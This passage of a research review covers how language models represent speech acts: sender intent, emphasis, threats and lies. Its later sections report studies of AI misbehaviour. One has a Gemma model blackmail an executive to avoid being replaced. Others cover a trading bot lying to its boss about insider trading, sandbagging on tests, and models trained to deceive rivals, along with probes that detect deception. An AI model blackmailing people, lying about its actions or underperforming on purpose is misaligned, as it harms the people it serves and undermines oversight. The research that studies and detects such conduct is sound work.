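The unsteered replies show that the models used the sender's intent to some extent, although Kwon describes it as "discarded". Both Qwen models offered feedback about twice as often to senders who wanted it as to those who didn't. If offering feedback counts as a guess that the sender wants criticism, and withholding it as a guess that the sender doesn't, the guesses are right about 71% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B, 70% for Qwen2.5-7B and 63% for Llama. The probe was right every time, so the replies still reflected the sender's intent less reliably than the probe did.

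The messages probably widened the gap, because they include the words "here it is" but no birdhouse or short story. In one reply that Kwon presents as a failure, the model offers to read the story and provide feedback "if you're willing to share", which is a sensible response to a missing attachment. Offering feedback is also milder than giving unrequested criticism. Two independent raters agreed fairly well about which replies offered feedback (a kappa of 0.70), so the label is reliable, but it doesn't distinguish such offers from unrequested criticism.

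The other three models already gave a suitable reply to senders who wanted recognition 82% to 93% of the time, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, did so 78% of the time. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the three with a clear gap have at most 8 billion parameters. The study therefore can't show how often current chatbots fail to reply suitably, only that a model can fail even when its hidden states contain the information it needs.

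### Changing the reply from inside

If a model has the information and doesn't use it, strengthening the information might fix the reply. Kwon first tried adding the difference between the two average hidden states at layer 24, where the probe was perfect, but this tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Using the probe's weights at layer 30 instead raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of suitable replies from 65% to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. Anything stronger made the text incoherent. Telling the model what the sender wanted gave a rate of 93%, while a vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

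The comparison with random directions is less impressive than the 98%. Kwon steered 24 messages both ways and scored each direction by the difference in how many replies gave feedback. On short replies from Qwen2.5-3B, the learned direction scored 14 and the best random direction 13. On longer replies, the learned direction fell to 4 because the model acknowledged the sender and then returned to offering feedback, while the best random direction scored 12. In Llama, the learned direction tied with the random directions on short replies and beat them by 7 to 3 on long ones. The effect stayed large at both lengths only in Qwen2.5-7B.

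The last column of the table raises a different doubt. Steering the Qwen models towards recognition also removed nearly all the feedback that senders had asked for, so the steering direction may simply switch feedback off. Kwon argues against this because the direction is nearly at right angles to one that separates replies with and without feedback. But the feedback would also disappear if steering made the model treat every sender as wanting praise. Asking the steered model what the sender wants would help to decide between these explanations. If it answers "praise" about someone who wrote "Be blunt", the direction carries information about the sender. If it answers "criticism" but still withholds criticism, the direction probably controls only the reply.

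Steering failed on another contrast, in which people described a difficulty and wanted either to be heard or to have it solved. Probes on six models identified which they wanted 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 57% for word counts. But steering along the learned direction scored 6 and 11 on the two models Kwon tried, while the best random directions scored 19 and 16. The models' ordinary replies differed a little between the two groups (Qwen2.5-3B offered solutions to 32% of people who wanted support and 50% of those who wanted help), so something in the messages affected them. Kwon found no evidence that the learned direction was responsible.

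### Wanting praise and asking for it

Even a perfect probe for what senders want wouldn't be a probe for illocutionary force. Someone who shows a birdhouse and writes "I'm proud of this one" may hope for praise. That praise would be an effect of the message, which Austin calls a perlocutionary effect. On Strawson's account, the message is a request for praise only if the sender also intends the reader to recognise that hope, and many people who fish for compliments would rather the reader didn't.

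None of Kwon's contrasts changes force alone. "Be blunt" is a request and "I'm proud of this one" is not, but the senders also want different things. When both senders make explicit requests, the force is the same but the content differs, since one asks for celebration and the other for criticism. In the contrast between the birthday present and the portfolio, the senders probably hope for different things, but neither is necessarily asking for anything.

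The experiments are still relevant to force, because wanting something done is the sincerity condition of a request. A reader who can't tell what speakers want will miss most indirect requests. To test whether a model also tracks force, an experimenter could keep the want the same and vary whether the sender makes it known. One sender might want praise but try to hide that, while another hints openly that they want it. A model that tracks force should treat only the second as having asked.

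### Emphasis and tone of voice

Other experiments from 2026 have found models whose hidden states contain more information than their answers do, and at least one of these models is much newer than Kwon's. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) used audiobooks in which software had marked each word as unstressed, stressed or strongly stressed. The model, Qwen3.8 27B, received only the text.

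| How the label was obtained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each word's commonest label | 62.0% |
| Probe on word embeddings, without context | 62.9% |
| Probe on hidden states | 66.7% |
| Asking the model, no examples | 58.6% |
| Asking the model, 500 examples | 62.0% |

The 3.8-point difference between the two probes comes from context. The model's answers don't reflect this gain and are no more accurate than looking up each word in a list. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis considered whether the model was ranking the words correctly but putting the boundaries between the three levels in the wrong place. Adjusting its answers with labelled data raised their accuracy only to 62.3%, so misplaced boundaries can't be the main reason.

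However, accuracy does not capture all the information in the answers. Among occurrences of the same word, the model's answers with 500 examples separated stressed from unstressed ones with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.69 for the probe and 0.52 for a probe without context. By this measure, the answers express nearly two thirds of the contextual information that the probe found.

Whether the model was wrong is also debatable. Two people reading the same text aloud gave a word the same label only 64% of the time. The probe learned from hundreds of speakers how such books are usually read, while the model may have given a different but defensible reading. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think this is the most likely explanation. If so, the gap comes partly from different meanings of "emphasis", and a similar gap could arise for requests if a model and its annotators defined "request" differently.

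Recordings can test force more directly, because the same words can be a statement with a falling tone and a question with a rising one. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, played such recordings to four models that accept speech. The researchers could separate questions from statements using the models' later layers, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, but a linear probe recovered only 0.23 to 0.41 of the one bit needed to tell them apart.

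They then compared how often each model recognised a question from the recording, from the transcript alone, and from the transcript with a note about the tone. One of the four models, DeSTA2.5-Audio, did no better with the recording than with the transcript alone. Of eleven combinations of model and task, some involving emotion, seven had a readable signal but still did worse than with the written note. Pushing hidden states towards "question" made models answer "question" more often, but indiscriminately, much as Kwon's steering removed feedback from everyone. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) also reports that speech models encode features such as emotion and speaking rate strongly in their early, audio-processing stage but often don't use them later.

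### When a readable distinction leaves choices unchanged

People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for this pattern in Gemma 3 4B. From 756 matched pairs of stories, they computed a direction at layer 18 that separated open from settled outcomes, including in new stories. Within pairs, however, the strength of this signal was almost unrelated to the model's gambling, with a correlation of 0.07 with the size of the bet and 0.001 with the preferred level of risk. Steering the model along the direction at five strengths, including a negative one, left the median bet unchanged.

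Their direction was a difference of averages from one layer. That kind of direction failed for Kwon before a different one at another layer succeeded, so other directions might have moved the bets. The model also couldn't report the distinction when asked. It labelled nearly every story "paper" and was right 52% of the time. It seems the researchers could read the information but the model made little use of it, at least in these two tasks. That isn't plainly a fault, since a careful gambler might also ignore whether a past loss had been settled. Okcu and colleagues found something similar in their maze. They could read the task from hidden states, but editing those states gave limited control over the next move, whereas inserting written reasoning from another decision redirected it.

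### Reading the input and producing the answer

One reason that information goes unused may be that a model first encodes a text and only later selects what its answer requires. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, tested this on yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or makes sense. They probed for the correct judgement in both the text being judged and the model's answer. Across models, tasks and ways of prompting, the model's accuracy correlated at 0.62 with the information found in the answer and at −0.15, close to no relationship, with the information found in the text.

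The second figure is partly a product of the method. The answer's hidden states belong to the words "yes" and "no", so a probe can do well whenever the model does by detecting which word it has written. Consistent with this, the answer's hidden states matched the model's behaviour best in the early layers, where they reflect little except the word itself. The figure of −0.15 is more informative, but it comes from comparing averages. On individual items, the probe on the text agreed somewhat with the model's behaviour, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.37 depending on the task.

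Waldis and colleagues also prevented the model from using its instructions at different points. When the model couldn't use them while processing the text but could while answering, accuracy fell by 4 points. When it couldn't use them at either stage, accuracy fell by 58 points, from about 66% to about 8%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must mostly have stopped answering yes or no, which is unsurprising because it could no longer see the question. The 4-point fall is better evidence for their conclusion, because it shows that the model encoded the text almost as usefully without knowing what it would have to judge.

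This suggests that probing a message such as "I'd appreciate corrections" could give different results from probing the start of the reply. Kwon's probe read the position just before the reply, where the model has already begun to choose its first word.

### Intent in base models

Kwon's probe was 99% accurate on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Mazzaccara and Bernardi found that base models, including some from the Qwen2.5 family, group sentences by grammar and that only tuned models group them by intent. Both findings can be true, because a probe can find intent even where it isn't prominent enough to show up in a principal component analysis.

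*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an analysis can entirely miss a property that a network has learned. In one example, a small network learned to classify its inputs by two properties, one easy to compute and one hard, and made no errors on either with new inputs. In the layer just before the answer, the easy property accounted for over half the variation and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the main components showed clear clusters for the easy property but no visible trace of the hard one.

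Properties that a network learns early tend to account for more of the variation, and the gap narrowed when the network learned the hard property first. If a language model learns to recognise questions by their grammar long before it learns to recognise requests, its base version should show much the same pattern that Mazzaccara and Bernardi found. Kwon's probe used up to 40 principal components, so it could have succeeded even if intent was missing from the first few.

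The two studies also tested different things. A base model that separates people wanting praise from people wanting criticism might still fail to separate "I'd appreciate corrections" from an ordinary statement. Training a probe on Mazzaccara and Bernardi's 400 sentences and testing it on new wordings would settle this, because their design already balances grammar against intent. Waldis and colleagues give some reason to expect the probe to succeed. They found that base models' hidden states held about as much information as tuned models' for the text, but much less for the answer. They measured information by a probe's accuracy, which tuning could leave unchanged while making intent more prominent.

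### When pragmatic skill appears in training

Tests of what models write are consistent with this, though they don't measure hidden states. Yu and colleagues gave 22 models short conversations with two possible replies. In one, a coworker who is asked "Are you going to the gym?" either admits to having slacked off lately or says, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The models had to explain what the speaker intended by each reply and why someone might choose it. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of 10 against reference answers that GPT-4o had written and people had checked.

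Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6. Models that had been through both of the usual tuning stages, first on example answers and then on pairs of answers ranked by preference, generally scored 8 or more. Some of that gain probably comes from better writing, because the task calls for a clear paragraph that responds to an instruction, and tuning teaches models to write that way. In direct comparisons, the base version of the largest OLMo-2 model beat the version tuned on example answers, 57% to 43%, but the preference-tuned version then won 92% of its comparisons with that same version. These swings seem more likely to reflect changes in how the models wrote than a sudden loss and recovery of insight into speakers.

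A simpler test, in which the model decides whether an indirect reply means yes or no, removes most of this problem. Guessing gives 50%. In 2023, Laura Ruis and colleagues found that base models did little better than that, with GPT-3 at 58%. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with newer base models and got 72% for OLMo-2-7B and 76% for OLMo-2-32B. Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 290 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, reached 64%. These models had evidently learned something about what speakers mean from predicting text, before anyone trained them to respond to a user.

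## Promises, threats and warnings

Most experiments on how language models internally represent an utterance's force concern requests and questions. Far fewer examine promises, threats and warnings, although the same sentence can serve as any of the three. "The photos will be online tomorrow" is a promise when a wedding photographer says it to the couple. It is a threat when it comes from a former partner who wants money, and a warning when it comes from a friend who has learned of the former partner's plan.

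### Who controls the outcome and who wants it

| | Who brings the outcome about | Does the hearer want it? | What the speaker takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | The speaker | Yes | An obligation to the hearer |
| Threat | The speaker, or someone the speaker can direct | No | A declared intention, but no obligation |
| Warning | Someone or something else | No | Responsibility for having good grounds |

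The last column matters most when the outcome doesn't happen. If no photos appear, the photographer has let the couple down and the friend was mistaken. The former partner has backed down and may lose some credibility, but has wronged nobody. Threats therefore fit awkwardly among Searle's commissives, even though someone making a threat announces a future act.

A threat requires more than a speaker who controls an outcome the hearer doesn't want. The linguist Bruce Fraser, in *Threatening Revisited* (1998), added the condition that the speaker must intend to intimidate the hearer by making the plan known. A dentist who says "I'll have to take the tooth out" controls something the patient dreads, but isn't making a threat, because the dentist doesn't intend to intimidate the patient.

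In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) trained language models on ordinary-looking data that had unexpected effects on behaviour. One effect they looked for was threatening users, which required a similar definition. They instructed the language model that judged the replies to check who would deliver the harm and whose interest the statement serves. A chatbot is giving a warning if it says that untested software can fail under load, however sternly it says so. If it mentions lost data as "something to think about before you downgrade", it is making a veiled threat even if it never says that it would delete anything, because the purpose of a statement can matter more than whether the speaker claims control over the harm.

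The instructions also exclude refusals and insults that contain no threat. A chatbot may say that it will end the conversation if the abuse continues. But it counts as a threat if the chatbot says it will end the conversation unless it gets something beyond civil behaviour, such as a good rating.

### Three test sentences

"If you don't pay, I'll publish the photos" is a threat if the hearer wants the photos kept private. Taken literally, it leaves open that the speaker will publish even after being paid. The threat works only if the hearer understands it as "only if you don't pay", an inference that linguists call *conditional perfection*. The hearer therefore also understands a promise not to publish if paid, which a blackmailer breaks by taking the money and publishing anyway.

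*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 313 people with 25 models on conditional sentences in four languages. People readily went beyond the literal meaning in ways that fit the context, whereas the models were inconsistent in reading "if" as "only if". The finding concerns conditionals in general, but if it extends to threats, a model could capture that the speaker may publish the photos and still miss the victim's reason for paying.

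"If you don't pay, the bank will foreclose" is a warning when the borrower's accountant says it and a threat when it comes from the loan officer who will make the decision. It is somewhere in between when it comes from a clerk who only passes the decision on. The words and the propositional content are the same in all three cases, so a reader has to know who is speaking to tell a threat from a warning.

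"I know where your daughter goes to school" mentions no future act, condition or demand. A neighbour might say it while offering to collect the girl, but from a debt collector it is a threat. The threat is as indirect as the request "Can you pass the salt?", because he states only that he is able to do harm. The parent has to infer both the harm and how to avoid it.

The collector's case also complicates Strawson's requirement that a speaker's intention be open. The collector wants the parent to recognise the threat, because otherwise it is useless, but he also wants to be able to deny it to the police. His intention is therefore open to the parent but hidden from the police. An annotator who sees only a transcript is in much the same position as the police.

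### When a threat is coercive

In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick listed conditions for one person to have coerced another. In the case of the photos, the blackmailer must threaten to publish in order to get the money, and the victim must know this. The threat must also make refusing substantially less attractive, and the victim must pay at least partly to avoid publication. Coercion therefore includes a perlocutionary effect. If the victim refuses and calls the police, the blackmailer has made a threat but hasn't coerced anyone, so the message alone can show an attempt at coercion but not whether it succeeded.

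Nozick also had to distinguish threats from offers, since "I'll give you the job if you move to Leeds" changes someone's options too. He compared what the speaker proposes with the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes the consequences of an action worse than they would otherwise be, and an offer makes them better. But "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. In one of his examples, an owner beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave would predict, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat him. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

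Later philosophers have mostly chosen one baseline. Alan Wertheimer, in his book *Coercion* (1987), argued for the moral one, so that a proposal is coercive only if refusing it would leave the hearer worse off than they have a right to be. David Zimmerman had objected to moral baselines in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), on the grounds that if we must know what people are entitled to before we can call a proposal coercive, we can't use its coerciveness to explain why it is wrong.

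Whether a threat is coercive can depend on whether its outcome is compared with what the recipient expected or with what he was entitled to. Suppose a bank has ignored a borrower's late payments for years and now says that it will foreclose. Foreclosure would leave him worse off than he expected, but the contract allows it. Blackmail over a true story is harder to judge. A newspaper that was about to run the story and offers to drop it for a fee gives its victim an option he would not otherwise have had. A blackmailer who would never have published without the prospect of payment takes away the victim's option of keeping the story private without paying. Both can send the same message, so a model could correctly recognise it as a threat and still lack the facts needed to say whether it is coercive.

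### What threat datasets count

Most labelled data use a much narrower idea of a threat. In 2018 Jigsaw released Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, insults, threats and other categories. For its moderation tool, Perspective, Jigsaw defines a threat as an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence. In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), Chen, Beland and colleagues adapted the World Health Organization's definition of violence and looked for threats of physical force in posts from Reddit, Parler and an incel forum. They compared these posts with the older YouTube Threat Corpus, whose annotators also counted sympathy with violence. In *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media* (2020), researchers searched for tweets containing threatening words and labelled them as dangerous or not.

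| Material | Items | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments (training set) | 159,571 | 478 (0.3%) |
| Reddit, Parler and incel forum posts | 30,000 | 243 (0.8%) |
| YouTube sentences | 28,643 | 1,387 (4.8%) |
| Tweets found with threatening words | 5,011 | 1,375 (27%) |

Under definitions like these, blackmail with photos and a bank's foreclosure would probably not count. The definitions also cover some utterances that aren't threats in the sense of the first table. Chen and colleagues include "Hang the traitors", which is closer to a directive because it urges other people to act. But they apply a test of control to some calls for violence. "The United States should invade Canada and kill everyone" doesn't count from an ordinary user, who doesn't control an army, but it might from the US president. "I am going to kill you" counts even if the writer lives on the other side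 of the world.

Three people coded each post, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.48). They disagreed about 676 posts, while a majority called 243 violent. If all the disagreements were about this label, at most 243 of the disputed posts had two votes for it, so a single coder flagged at least 433. Doubtful cases would then outnumber the threats. Many of these doubtful cases involved implied threats, hypothetical scenarios or satire.

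Hostile vocabulary is often enough to predict the label. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that only counts words, using all the violent posts and an equal number of random others. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 on their posts and 0.90 on the YouTube sentences. When they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, it still scored 0.74 to 0.80. They take this as a sign that violent language shares markers across platforms. But most random posts have nothing to do with violence, so the classifier may have learned mainly to recognise the subject. It often missed euphemisms and historical allusions, such as references to guillotines.

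The tweets offer a harder comparison, so they better show how well vocabulary identifies threats. The researchers found them with a list of threatening words, yet labelled only 27% as dangerous. Their rules excluded threats about sport and threats with friendly emojis. Threatening words make a threat much more likely, but most tweets that contain them aren't threats. A probe would need to separate the threats from the other tweets with these words before anyone could conclude that it detects more than hostility.

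Forensic linguists work with threats that someone has already reported or prosecuted. Tammy Gales studied a corpus of these threats and found that the writers soften their language as well as strengthen it. This is some reason to doubt that violent vocabulary would identify the threats that matter in court. But a corpus of known threats can't by itself show how often similar wording is harmless.

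### Commitments in email and German tweets

Email is a better source of promises than telephone chat. In *Learning to Classify Email into "Speech Acts"* (2004), William Cohen, Vitor Carvalho and Tom Mitchell used the label "commit" for messages that commit the sender to a future course of action. Microsoft researchers later trained classifiers to find sentences such as "I'll send the report by end of day", so that software could remind people of them. In *Domain Adaptation for Commitment Detection in Email* (2019), Azarbonyad, Sim and White reported that these classifiers worked well on the email collection they were trained on but worse on another. Each classifier seems to have relied partly on how one organisation writes. Work email also contains few threats, so a study that took its promises from email and its threats from social media would mostly compare workplace messages with online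 arguments.

A German dataset of tweets includes both promises and threats, but very few of either. Plakidis, Leitner and Rehm (2025), in *Automated Speech Act Classification in Offensive German Language Tweets*, used 600 tweets, five-sixths of them from categories of offensive language. Of 1,959 sentences, 13 commit the writer to something, one is a refusal and six are threats. One sentence labelled a threat uses the verb "warn" and doesn't say who will do the warning: "It will be time to warn this sick person!" (translated from German).

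Five of the six threats came from offensive tweets, but 83% of all the sentences did too, so threats were no more common in offensive tweets than in the others. Six examples are too few to establish much, but they illustrate that offensiveness and threat are different properties, which a general toxicity score would combine.

Plakidis and colleagues had too few examples to teach a model the difference between threats and promises, so they merged all 20 sentences into one commissive class. Their best classifier, a German version of BERT, had an average F1 of 69% across six classes, where F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are right. It scored 58% on commissives, but each test set contained only four, so a single sentence could change the result considerably. Its 91% on directives is less impressive than it looks because more than half of them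 are just the name of the person addressed, such as "@Metalwilli", which a classifier can recognise by the @ sign.

They also gave the speech-act labels to a classifier for offensive language, which might have helped if offensive writers favour certain acts. F1 fell from 68.0% to 65.3%. With only 600 tweets, the fall may be noise, but there is no sign of a benefit. The labels could have provided almost no information about threats, because there were only six.

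### What researchers have found inside models

No published probe, sparse feature or steering experiment appears to separate threats from promises or warnings while keeping the content fixed. The closest findings are about hostility in general, or about whether a model goes on to make a threat itself.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million directions, or "features". Their list of safety-relevant features includes one for mentions of violence, malice, extremism, hatred, threats and other explicitly negative acts. A news report about a threat might activate such a feature as strongly as a threat would, and "I know where your daughter goes to school" might not activate it at all. The list has no separate feature for threatening or promising. But it is a small selection, and promises wouldn't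 be expected among features for dangerous content, so the absence of both is very weak evidence that the model lacks them.

Templeton and colleagues' search method is more useful here than that particular feature. They often compared a set of texts that shared a concept with a contrasting set that lacked it, and kept the features that were active on every text in the first set and none in the second. One could run the same search with the foreclosure sentence, putting loan officers in one set and accountants in the other. Jing and colleagues looked for commissives, but that class doesn't separate promises from threats.

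*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that neither threatening models nor offering them a tip had a meaningful effect on their scores in difficult academic tests. Some individual answers changed a lot, but not predictably. This result concerns perlocutionary effects, and a model might recognise a threat without being able to answer any better.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* studies a model producing a threat. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, plays an office assistant that learns it is due to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. It blackmails the executive in about two-thirds of runs with the same prompt. The experimenter collected 83 runs that ended in blackmail and a matched set that didn't, and trained a probe on each of the model's 48 layers.

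At the point where the model's leverage first came up, no probe could reliably predict what the model would do. By the end of the written reasoning, the AUROC was about 0.74. The experimenter thinks this shows that the model commits to an action gradually. That may be right, but by then the written reasoning also differs between runs, and the hidden states reflect those differences. A classifier given only the written reasoning might do as well or better, and comparing the two would show whether the probe had found anything that a person couldn't read in the text.

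Steering against the direction that separated the two groups lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, which is within the noise. Removing that direction from every layer brought the rate to zero, but only because the model wrote gibberish. The experimenter then made a new direction from 20 pairs of sentences, each describing the same situation in a desperate tone and in a calm one, and steered with it at layer 16.

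| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Coherent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| Calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, double strength | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 15 runs per row. If so, calm steering reduced blackmail from ten runs to two, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Steering toward "desperate" added only two blackmail runs, but three other runs became incoherent, so nearly all the coherent runs may have ended in blackmail. The experiment did not test random directions at single strength, which gave the clearest result. At double strength, the random directions made every run incoherent, while the calm direction left most runs coherent, which suggests that its effect is more than general disruption.

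It is less clear what the direction controls. It had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with the direction that failed, and the experimenter wonders whether the remaining 25% holds the emotional part. The remainder is actually about 44%, because a cosine of 0.75 leaves 1 − 0.75² of one direction's squared length perpendicular to the other. The layers and strengths also differed. A calmer model might also be less inclined to do anything drastic, including things that aren't threats. The experiment doesn't test whether calm steering changes how the model classifies someone else's message, which is what matters for a detector.

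### A test that keeps the sentence fixed

The photo sentence could provide a better test. An experimenter would describe the situation first, then read the model's hidden state at the end of "The photos will be online tomorrow."

| Speaker and hearer | Speaker controls it | Hearer wants it | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer to the couple | Yes | Yes | Promise |
| Guest who has asked the photographer, to the couple | No | Yes | Good news |
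| Friend who has heard of the plan, to the victim | No | No | Warning |
| Former partner who wants money, to the victim | Yes | No | Threat |
| Magazine editor, as a courtesy, to the person pictured | Yes | No | Notice |

The editor's row is needed because a linear probe could do well on the other four without finding anything specific to threats. Suppose the model encodes two separate facts, that the speaker controls the outcome and that the hearer doesn't want it. A probe that adds one point for each gives the threat 2, the promise and the warning 1, and the good news 0, which separates the threat perfectly from the other three. But it also gives 2 to the editor's notice, which isn't a threat. A probe has picked up what the speaker is trying to do by speaking only if it scores the former partner's threat above the editor's notice.

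The situations would also need controls for wording. For threats and warnings, the experimenter can reorder the same words, as in the earlier pair about Ana, Ben and the report:

- Carl dreads the photos coming out, and Ana wants his money. Ana, not Ben, decides what goes online. Ana tells Carl, "The photos will be online tomorrow."
- Carl dreads the photos coming out, and Ana wants his money. Ben, not Ana, decides what goes online. Ana tells Carl, "The photos will be online tomorrow."

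In the second version Ana may be warning Carl or trying to profit from Ben's plan, so human readers would have to confirm the label. Arai and Ren's work on questions offers a way to produce many such situations. They started with 23 verbs that name acts, from four of Searle's classes including commissives, and varied the situation around each question to fit the act. Held-out sentences could include "They'll be at your house on Friday."

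Activation patching between these situations could then show whether the model uses the distinction. If it does, patching should change whether the model says the absence of photos means a broken promise, an abandoned threat or a mistaken warning.

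## Assertions and lies

If an analyst tells a client, "The report is finished," knowing that it isn't, the analyst is lying. The lie has the same force as an honest assertion and differs from it in sincerity, so even a perfect detector of assertions would have an AUROC of 0.5 for distinguishing lies from honest assertions.

A probe that separates lies from honest statements must therefore be detecting something other than force. The table uses the analyst's sentence in seven situations to show several things the probe could be detecting.

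| Situation | Asserted? | True? | Does the speaker believe it? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honest mistake: the analyst hasn't noticed a missing chapter | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary lie | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Failed lie: a colleague finished the report overnight without telling the analyst | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open lie: the analyst knows that the client has seen the unfinished draft | Yes | No | No | No |
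| Misleading truth: the analyst hopes the client will assume that the auditors have approved the report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An actor says the line on stage | No | No | No | No |

A probe for truth would flag the honest mistake and miss the failed lie. A probe for belief would flag all the lies, but it would also flag the actor and miss the misleading truth. A probe for the intention to mislead would flag the misleading truth and miss the open lie. All three probes would get perfect scores on a dataset that contains only honest statements and ordinary lies, so researchers couldn't use those scores to tell which one they had built.

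### Training on honest and deceptive instructions

Much later work builds on a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues insert a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as if the model had written it, once with instructions to pretend to be an honest person and once with instructions to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then train a linear probe on the statement's hidden states to distinguish the two versions. They leave out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe can't use the words that settle whether it is true.

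Both halves of this surface-matched pair contain the same statement, so the probe can't be learning whether the statement is true. It could instead have learned to detect an intention to deceive, a deceptive character, or a trace of the word "deceptive" from the instructions.

The word alone can't explain how well the probe did in some other scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that trades on inside information, against company policy. Its boss then asks whether it had any inside information, and nobody tells the model to lie. Another involves *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across its test scenarios, the probe had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses, it reportedly caught at least 96% of the deceptive ones.

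Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the experiment and found a mistake in how that threshold was set. The released code pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the ordinary responses, when it should have averaged the scores within each response first. With this corrected, the share of deceptive responses caught in role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROCs don't depend on a threshold, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

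The method has also done much worse elsewhere. Natarajan and colleagues used the same pair of instructions with Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, with 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict answers they otherwise give. They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, and the average rose to 0.797 with the best of these for each dataset. Some of that gain is inevitable because they chose the best probes after seeing the results. A single probe that they chose using separate examples averaged 0.721.

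Probes trained on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The hidden states therefore contained enough information to separate deceptive responses from honest ones, but different datasets seem to need different probes. There may be several kinds of deception, or each dataset may have its own features that distinguish its deceptive responses.

Natarajan and colleagues also report that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. A good reading of force would help here because it could exclude sentences that nobody is asserting.

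### When the true answer is also the expected one

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe for truth can detect something else instead. The model's instructions state whether an access flag is 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. With allies, the true answer is always the expected answer (the one the model is supposed to give), so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for truth has an AUROC of 1 − a for the expected answer.

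Jayabahu used rewards to train versions of Gemma 2 9B on this game until they lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth when tested on rivals, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for truth, so the truth could still be decoded from the model. This second probe had about twice as many examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The probe may also have detected only a copy of the flag's value from the instructions. When models had to work out the value themselves, none lied reliably enough for a fair test.

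The probe's predictions don't always reverse like this. In two other models, which learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the flag's value, the probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The training examples alone don't determine which property a probe will track in a new situation.

### Why lies are hard to label

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't have enough of these examples. (Chughtai also worked on the 2025 probe.) The paper focuses on *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

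Much deceptive behaviour could be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the dog probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice seems closer to the dog, although its answers are false and the training data may label them as lies.

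Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture before having him say that all the documents were secure. MASK counts this as dishonest, but a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. The insider-trading scenario is ambiguous in the same way, because the model is playing a bot called Alpha.

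Instructions can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. In the first case, Gemini may be making an honest mistake when it says "I am Qwen".

People infer an animal's beliefs from what it does, by assuming that it wants things like food. Smith and colleagues point out that it is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. In an ordinary conversation, a model also only produces text, so there is no other behavior to compare with what it says. If it gives two contradictory answers, neither is better evidence of what it believes than the other.

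### Models with beliefs that researchers can check

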